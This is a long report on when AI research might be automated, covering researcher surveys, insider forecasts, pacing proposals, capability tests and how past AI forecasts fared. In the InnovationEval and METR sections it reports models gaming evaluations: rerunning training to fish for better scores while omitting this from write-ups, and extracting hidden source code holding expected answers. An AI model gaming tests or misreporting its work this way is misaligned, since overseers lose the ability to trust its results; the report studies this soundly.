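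Field and colleagues defined the technology broadly, telling participants to think of AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. They chose this over a stricter definition, AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, to avoid steering participants toward a particular scenario. A participant could see a clear path to a meaningful contribution but major obstacles to replacement, so the broad definition may make company researchers look more confident about full automation than they are.

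The sample wasn't random, and the groups were small. Only seven participants were current company researchers, so moving two of them to another category would noticeably change the results. People who publish on self-improving AI, or who agree to talk about it for an hour, have probably thought about it more than most of their colleagues. Field developed the interview categories alone. For the charts, including the one on clear paths and obstacles, the team had Anthropic's Claude sort the transcripts. Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The interviews also predate the wide use of AI agents in company research that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, which could have changed minds on either side.

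### How participants explain the divide

Participants with experience of the companies attributed the difference partly to seeing progress firsthand. A former company researcher said the arguments people had made two and four years earlier for why progress would soon stop had "just turned out to be false". People outside the companies can read about the same progress, but usually later and in less detail.

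The gap in information could grow if companies keep their best research models for internal use, as ten of the 20 participants with a clear view on the matter expected. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. As one reason for secrecy, the same former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the model than by renting it out.

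Participants at the companies also said that university researchers who strongly believe in rapid progress often leave to join a leading AI company, which raises the share of believers at the companies and lowers it at universities. More sceptical participants said that a company has a reason to exaggerate what its technology will soon do when it has to raise billions of dollars from investors, whereas a professor has to satisfy reviewers.

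Academics also face pressure to be skeptical. One professor, who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, said of academic culture, "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Another participant said academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought they might worry about losing funding. Field and colleagues add that decades of broken promises about AI have made universities wary.

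The two groups also differ in how much they discuss recursive improvement. Every participant from a leading company reported discussing it regularly at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about it. That doubt fits the AI Impacts survey, in which few respondents had thought extensively about the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

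The apparent difference between companies and universities may also be partly geographic. A professor from China described widespread disbelief there and said that Chinese companies concentrate on applications that make money. Participants with experience of Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism. The leading American companies are concentrated in Silicon Valley, so if Silicon Valley is the exception, their employees' views may partly reflect where they work.

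The former company researchers could in principle help separate these explanations. They once chose to work at a company and have seen it from the inside, but they no longer depend on it for a salary. Their mixed views suggest that seeing the progress up close doesn't convince everyone. However, there were only four of them, and people who leave may have had doubts from the start.

### What insiders do about it

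Some insiders have acted as though they take early dates seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That is far more people than any interview study has reached, and many of them asked for limits on work their own employers want to do. But the letter doesn't measure how likely the signers think early automation is, since someone who sees a 10% chance of full automation by 2030 could sign it as readily as someone who sees a 90% chance.

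Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new leading model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own wait of 14 days. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

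Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period absurdly short. Over six model generations, the waiting periods would total only 84 days. Such short delays are weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. The six-week delay to pretraining is somewhat better evidence, because a company in a close race gives up more by starting its next model that late.

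Such limits could also make insiders' dates wrong for reasons unrelated to the technology. The surveys ask when machines could do the job, while OpenAI's target is for a system it builds. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement and that it shouldn't necessarily pursue a rapid version. It could miss its March 2028 target for an automated researcher because of a law or a decision to wait.

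Investors are also funding attempts to automate AI research. Clark notes that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with that goal, raised $500 million. The returns from success would be so large that a one-in-ten chance might be enough for its backers, so their investment doesn't show that they think success is likely.

AI companies still want human researchers. At an AI conference in July 2026, The Information found a constant line of young PhDs at OpenAI's booth waiting to talk to its researchers and recruiters, although internships for humans were likely to be scarce. Recruiting them is consistent with a 2028 target for a supervised AI researcher, because people will have to supervise it. Until then, each new hire can direct a growing number of agents.

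## Why AI research might be automated late or early, and what tests show

AI research should be hard to automate because it depends on judging ideas whose value may take months to establish. But nearly all of the work happens on computers, where machines can practise and software can often score the results, which should make it easy to automate. Since 2025, tests and company figures have given some indication of which factor matters more.

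### The slowest task sets the date

A job becomes fully automatable only when machines can do the hardest thing in it. This matters most for jobs with many parts, and Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in AI research. Suppose that each of sixty tasks has a 95% chance of falling to machines by a certain year. If the tasks were independent of each other, the chance that all sixty had fallen would be

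$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

The tasks aren't independent, because a better model usually gets better at many things at once. If AI could do either all of the tasks or none of them, the chance of it doing the whole job would be 95%. The actual chance is somewhere between that and the figure for independent tasks, so it is consistent to expect AI to do almost any given research task soon and still doubt that it will do the whole job.

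Surgeons and lawyers also do many different things, so the variety of tasks alone can't justify putting AI research last. Machines also don't have to take over everything that researchers now do. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos about their findings if they can communicate in other ways, and that they might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. Only a task that is both necessary and unusually hard could delay automation of the job for decades.

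### Judging which ideas to test

People who expect AI research to be automated late usually point to judgment, which researchers often call taste. For instance, someone has to decide whether a training recipe that worked on a small model is worth trying on a large one. Even a leading company can make only a few such decisions a year at the largest scale, and the result may come months later, mixed up with the effects of dozens of other changes. Companies teach models to write code by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the programs that pass tests, but there are far fewer large training runs to learn from.

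AI's record in mathematics fits this argument. OpenAI's models have produced major results in the field, where a computer can check a formally written proof. Researchers have to follow a promising research direction for a while before they can judge it.

Running more experiments can partly make up for poor judgment about which ideas to try. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works but only one in a hundred of a machine's does, the machine needs ten times as many experiments per success. That is an obstacle when each experiment costs a million dollars, but not when it costs a few dollars.

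It isn't clear how much AI progress depends on researchers' judgment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Improving a dataset takes a lot of patient filtering and retesting, which an AI system could do even with poor research judgment. But choosing the filters also takes some judgment, and the study's models used far less computing power than a leading company's do.

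### When chips are scarce

More researchers, human or artificial, may not help much if they all have to wait for the same chips. A simple way to write this is

$$R = L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

where $R$ is the pace of research, $L$ the amount of labor and $C$ the computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the two inputs as about equally important, so that $a$ is one half. A hundred times as much labor then makes research ten times as fast. If labor and computing power are useful only in a fixed ratio, the extra labor makes no difference at all.

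Smaller experiments need fewer chips, but their results can mislead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) invents an example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient, but makes training runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that tested only small models might discard it. Davidson thinks this problem probably slows progress only slightly, but that conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their improvements.

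Scarce computing power is a better argument against a sudden acceleration in AI progress than against early automation of AI research. If a machine did a researcher's job better and more cheaply, using the same share of chips for experiments, the occupation would be fully automatable even if AI then advanced no faster than before. Scarce chips delay automation less directly, by slowing the progress needed to build such a machine and by making it more expensive to run, because it uses hardware that could be running experiments.

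### Near last, but not necessarily late

A machine that could do all AI research might soon be able to do any other job, because it could work out how to build a machine for that job. On this view, AI researcher belongs near the end of the list, but even the last jobs could be automated soon. Someone could expect AI research to become automatable in 2029 and almost everything else by 2031. The order of the jobs in the AI Impacts surveys is therefore compatible with much earlier dates than respondents gave.

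Most of them probably didn't reason this way, since the European and North American groups in 2016 expected the full automation of labor to come 45 years or more after the automation of AI researchers. The argument also works better for some jobs than for others. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI would speed up research most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A machine that could do AI research would still need robots, and time to test them in real houses, before it could replace an electrician, so AI research would be automated before much manual work.

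### Why it might come early

A machine does not need a body to do AI research. Replacing a surgeon or an electrician requires hands that work safely in cramped, unpredictable spaces, while AI researchers work almost entirely with text, code and numbers. Their experiments run on computers, so a machine can start one, read the result and start another without a technician.

Much of the work can also be scored, for example by whether a program passes its tests or whether a new training method lowers the error on unseen text. Developers can use these scores as rewards when they train a model, so AI can practise this part of the job far more than any person could.

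For the parts of AI research without a score, companies have material that nobody else has, including their own code, internal discussions and unpublished records of failed experiments. They also have a strong financial motive to automate the work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A discovery that cut this bill by a tenth would save almost $1 billion a quarter, so even a very expensive machine researcher could pay for itself.

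The weakness of this case is that scores cover what is easy to measure. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. AI could become very good at the first while improving only slowly at the second. One way to test this is to have a model carry out an entire research project on its own.

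### InnovationEval

In October 2026, Owen and Bye ran an evaluation called InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can invent a machine learning technique as good as a recently published one. For the published technique, they chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Post-training is the stage that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

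Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one chip for 125 days, and no internet access. Each model had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

They also tried newer models that had probably memorized the paper, and gave Fable 5 the text in a separate run:

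| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after equal running time |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 | Full text supplied | Below the original |

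Under a more generous comparison, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have reached its result by copying older techniques, so even the 15% isn't clearly the result of an invention.

The runs with the paper are more surprising, because many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected having ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. The models in these runs had the idea and still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had, so execution at this level isn't solved either.

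Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs when progress stalled and keeping the best scores. If the scores of ten identical runs vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best will on average be about $1.5\sigma$ above the mean, even if the method hasn't improved. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which would reduce the time saved by using the models.

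The 15% is measured against SDPO, a published success. Most human projects with the same budget wouldn't produce anything as good, so the 15% isn't the share of a researcher's ability that AI has reached. This version of the test also used only one invention, and the result could be quite different with another. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

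### Longer tasks and more cheating

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

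| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Based partly on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is compatible with that judgment, placing all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

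In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence on newer public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that skills relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### A paper that passed review

The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, carries out the whole research process from idea to finished paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organizers' agreement. One paper, which reported that a training method had failed to help, scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as planned.

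But this was a workshop, which accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with about 32% at the main conference. On average, about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. One of Sakana's three was, a slightly worse result, but with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. Sakana's staff had also picked the three from a larger set of machine-written papers, and they judged that none met the main conference's standard.

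The 2025 workshop paper was still a fairly complete piece of research, produced without human writing or coding. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would not have an even chance of producing a main-conference paper until 2042, so the workshop paper suggests that their date was too late. It is weaker evidence about when the whole job will be automated, because a researcher has to produce good work repeatedly and know which of it is good.

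### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Tests of single projects can miss what happens when thousands of people use AI every day. Pachocki's November 2026 post gives a broader measure, the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this loss, also called log-perplexity, on unseen text from its own code.

Cotra and Denain fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, the second 7.1 times as steep as the first. The steeper slope could mean that AI has begun to do much of the research, but loss also falls when a company uses more computing power, finds better data or fixes a fault in its training. The record has one number per model, which isn't enough to separate these causes.

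In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power almost at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

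If so, much of the improvement since February was catching up, and the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in early 2023 to about 0.76 in late 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70, rather than five months.

The bend may also look sharper than it was. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the record understates the progress made after GPT-4.

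Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Two broader indexes of model capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens to answer a hard question.

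### How much faster the companies work

Anthropic has made the most detailed estimates of how much AI speeds up its own research. In August 2026 it reported a large gain, but less than a doubling in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

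METR also made its own estimate, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

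The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

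The blogger nostalgebraist suggests one such alternative in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later, and coding agents had little to do with it.

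A separate analysis by Epoch AI gives this some support. It found that progress accelerated on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth. The fourth allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about why the faster pace has continued.

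### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, gives the reasoning. Overall progress is the growth of computing power, $g_C$, plus the growth of efficiency from better methods, $g_A$. If the total doubles while computing power grows as before, the growth of efficiency has to rise by a factor of

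$$\frac{2(g_C+g_A)-g_C}{g_A} = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

This factor is between 2.5 and 3 if $g_C$ is between 50% and 100% of $g_A$. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labor and computing power are equally important, labor has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is that a tenfold gain is needed by late 2026.

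Anthropic staff informally report about 12, up from the median of 4 in the March poll. The agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because that figure depends heavily on assumptions and people are bad at judging their own productivity. When Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

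Measures of code have a different weakness, because the amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful code. By the logic of Amdahl's law, according to a discussion started by Kwa, a METR researcher, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code if every project needs as much other work as coding. A company that writes many times as much code as before may just be testing more ideas of the same average quality.

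A tenfold gain, if real, is compatible with the poor results on InnovationEval, because people at Anthropic choose the projects, notice when a result looks wrong and stop the agents from wasting time. The models in Owen and Bye's test did not have this help.

### Data that fit both views

Better data may not settle the argument soon. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the January 2026 report of a July 2025 expert workshop, found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Experts with different views also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same new evidence differently.

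Explanations of the doubling at Anthropic, for example, depend on assumptions about whether labor can replace computing power. Someone who assumes that it partly can will conclude, as Cotra does, that AI is already doing most of the research labor. But if the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, extra labor can't have caused the doubling, and there must be another cause, such as reasoning training.

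People also make different assumptions about the tasks AI can't yet do. If these are like the ones it has already learned, the 15% score on InnovationEval should rise, and could be close to 100% in a year. If they depend on a kind of judgment that practice on scored tasks doesn't teach, AI could go on speeding up the rest of the job for years without being able to do the whole job alone.

Repeating InnovationEval with new inventions would help tell these apart, because it tests the whole process and not only the parts with scores. The CSET report also recommends collecting indicators more systematically. According to the report, the available information depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the redactions in METR's assessment ten months later suggest this hasn't changed much.

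### The job in late 2026

Epoch AI's six groups of tasks are now at quite different stages:

| Part of the job | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building | Mostly automated at leading companies, with people directing and reviewing the code |
| Running | AI can run small experiments alone; there is little public evidence about the largest training runs |
| Communicating | AI can write a complete paper, but people have to check it for inflated claims |
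| Analyzing | Partly automated, and unreliable when a disappointing result needs an honest reading |
| Designing | AI can design and test methods, but hasn't matched a recent human invention in Owen and Bye's test |
| Deciding what to work on | Mostly done by people |

The table applies to the leading companies, and their unreleased models may be further along. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. According to Cotra, Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast and AI to be a plausible cause. A company can cross that threshold while people still choose the research directions and decide which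 results to believe.

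## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI research will become fully automatable late this century. But AI Impacts also asked about dozens of narrower milestones, and AI has now either reached many of these or missed the expected date. Survey respondents expected progress in mathematics, code and text much later than it came, and progress in robots and games somewhat too early. Company insiders have also made forecasts with specific dates. Most of their best-known wrong forecasts expected progress too early, though their record is harder to score.

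### Eleven milestones

The table shows the year by which the aggregate forecast in the 2016 or 2023 survey gave each event a 50% chance of happening. Outcomes up to 2023 are based on *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, which compared the forecasts with what AI had done by then. "Too early" means the forecast year came before the event.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% year | What has happened by December 2026 | Forecast |
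|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat champions in 2019 | About right |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2019 | Not by 2023; no well-known success since | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2023; robots now fold laundry, but apparently not that fast | Too early |
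| Write simple algorithms in clear Python | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | Too late |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Too late |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless trucks run on some routes | Probably too early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | Too late |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | AI proves such theorems, mostly on problems that people choose | Too late for proving, open for finding |
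| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 | By October 2026 | Slightly too late |
| Run a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference | 2023 | 2042 | A machine-written workshop paper passed review in 2025 | Probably too late |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem without help | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | Too late |

The largest errors are in mathematics. The 2016 respondents thought AI would not match the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates, until the middle of the century. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. By 2022 the median answer had already moved up to 2027, according to Alexander.

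Truck driving is the only one of the four named occupations whose automation date, as forecast in 2016, is near. Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but a few highway routes are only a small part of the job. Respondents in 2023 had already given a later date of about 2035.

Of the milestones that AI has clearly reached, fine-tuning is the closest to AI research. In Owen and Bye's InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training code, ran the experiments and improved a language model without help. The survey's version of the task differs in starting with a one-sentence instruction and a download from the internet, but neither difference makes it much harder.

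These eleven rows deliberately include misses in both directions, so counting them doesn't fairly measure the forecasts' accuracy. Any such count would also overrepresent forecasts that were too late. If AI reaches a milestone ahead of schedule, the error is visible at once, but a forecast for 2050 can't be shown to be too early until 2050.

### Scoring the whole list

Patrick Levermore (2023) avoided some of this problem by scoring all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey on one date, in February 2023. For each task, Levermore took the probability that respondents had given for that time and compared it with the outcome. The Brier score is the average squared error,

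$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

The respondents scored 0.21. Levermore judged that ten of the milestones had happened by then and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (about 0.29).

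So in early 2023 the respondents had the overall pace about right. It's less clear that they knew which milestones would come first. Ten out of 32 is 31%, and a forecaster who had simply given every task a 31% chance would have scored

$$\frac{10}{32}\times\frac{22}{32}\approx 0.21$$

which is the same. Nobody knew that figure in 2016, of course. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests some skill at telling easy tasks from hard ones, though that was a single shuffle. Even by then, AI had moved faster than respondents expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

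Alexander graded the same survey even more favorably, judging that six milestones were forecast too early, six too late, and the history essay exactly right, at 2023. But Alexander used the median answers to the fixed-probabilities wording, while the aggregate forecast that Grace and colleagues published for the essay was 2026. Of the eleven milestones that Alexander counted as achieved, at least nine came before the year in the aggregate forecast, and four other milestones were overdue. Whether the 2016 respondents seem unbiased or seem to have expected slower progress than occurred therefore depends partly on which of their answers one uses.

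The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than its respondents expected, eight of them outside the range to which respondents had given 90% of their probability. No milestones had arrived later than expected, but none could have, because the article appeared in 2023 and the earliest forecast date was 2024.

Some of the errors were about tasks that AI could already do, because AI Impacts had kept the old questions. Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected a machine to play that well in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that the survey covered only unsolved tasks, and so thought the question required more than Pluribus had done. But that can't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those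 milestones ranged from four to ten years.

### Dates that slip

One explanation is that people give a similar number of years whenever they are asked, instead of predicting a particular date. They give a task that sounds moderately hard "five to ten years" in both 2016 and 2022, even if researchers have made most of the necessary progress in between. Alexander found that the forecast date for the median task was three years later in the second survey than in the first, half the six-year shift that would result from repeating the same number of years.

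Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey. Fifteen had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, but its report charted 18, so the comparison is probably limited to those. If so, the three that moved earlier were most likely competing in the Putnam, proving publishable theorems and writing a bestselling novel. Respondents in 2016 had put all three more than 30 years away.

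Oddly for a period in which AI improved so quickly, respondents gave later dates for many tasks they had thought were near, and earlier dates for a few they had thought were remote. They also moved the date for AI researcher earlier, so they can't simply have been repeating a habitual number of years. But someone who answers "50 years" may mean little more than "very hard", and the surveys have been furthest off on very hard problems.

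### A famous mathematics problem

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. Respondents gave AI an even chance of managing the task within 27 years, by 2050, which was three years after their date for HLMI.

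Three years later, on November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the proof's length at 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. There is no readable version, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

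The proof is correct, but it doesn't meet the survey's condition because it still took a good deal of input from a human expert. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, first in a simpler area of mathematics and then in one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. Alpöge says that an important idea near the end came from Claude.

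OpenAI's results from the month before fit the condition much better. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. AI Impacts described almost exactly this setup, a list of problems with one instruction and no further help.

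On any ordinary reading, AI reached the milestone in 2026, about 24 years ahead of the forecast. AI Impacts asked for only one solution from the list, and it gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples, not as a minimum. A strict judge could still object that few open problems are as famous as those examples, and that "progress" isn't a solution. Someone who insists on a Millennium problem would have to find out how far people had steered the work behind OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

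Respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to outdo people at every task before it solved a problem like this, but in December 2026 AI still can't do a good part of an AI researcher's job unaided. A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, but respondents may have relied on it when they judged a problem no mathematician can solve to be harder than anything people do every day. Computers can check proofs, so AI can attempt thousands of problems and keep the proofs that pass.

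That also limits what the case implies about jobs. OpenAI's model made progress on at most about 9% of the problems it received. One success is enough to reach the milestone, but an employer would also care how often the model fails.

The separate milestone about publishable theorems is closer to a job because AI has to do the work "routinely and autonomously", including "generating the theorems to prove". OpenAI's October results show that AI can prove a great many new results, but people supplied the problems, so they don't show whether AI can decide which results are worth proving. AI researchers likewise say that choosing questions is the hardest part of their own work to automate.

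### Benchmarks

Experienced forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and subject experts in its 2022 tournament had predicted slower progress than occurred on three well-known tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the tournament's 169 participants could revise their answers until October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

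Forecasts were still too low after three years of visible progress. Soon after LEAP's late-2025 survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. That was more than double the median expert's forecast for 2026 (14%) and matched the forecast for the end of 2030.

The miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section then had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems AI had already solved.

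With so few problems, luck could also have played a part. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its chance of solving at least five out of 15 would be

$$\sum_{k=5}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.14^k\,0.86^{15-k}\approx 0.05$$

That makes luck an unlikely explanation for any one model's score. Luck is a somewhat better explanation for the best score among many models, which is what the question counted, but the experts should have allowed for that too.

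Companies compare their models on well-known tests and train for the skills those tests measure, so scores can rise faster than ability at work that only loosely resembles the tests. Forecasts of benchmark scores may therefore go wrong for a reason that doesn't apply to forecasts about jobs. For example, a forecaster who underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro didn't necessarily underestimate progress in software engineering.

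### Insiders' forecasts that have come due

No survey has asked company insiders the same questions for ten years, so any list of their forecasts depends on what someone happened to write down. This one includes hits and misses, and two people who were only loosely insiders at the time:

| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google | 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025 |
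| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and later of xAI | 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened its first small service in 2025 |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 2022 | About an 8% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Not on time |
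| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code within twelve months | Not on time |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | The company announced it on time |
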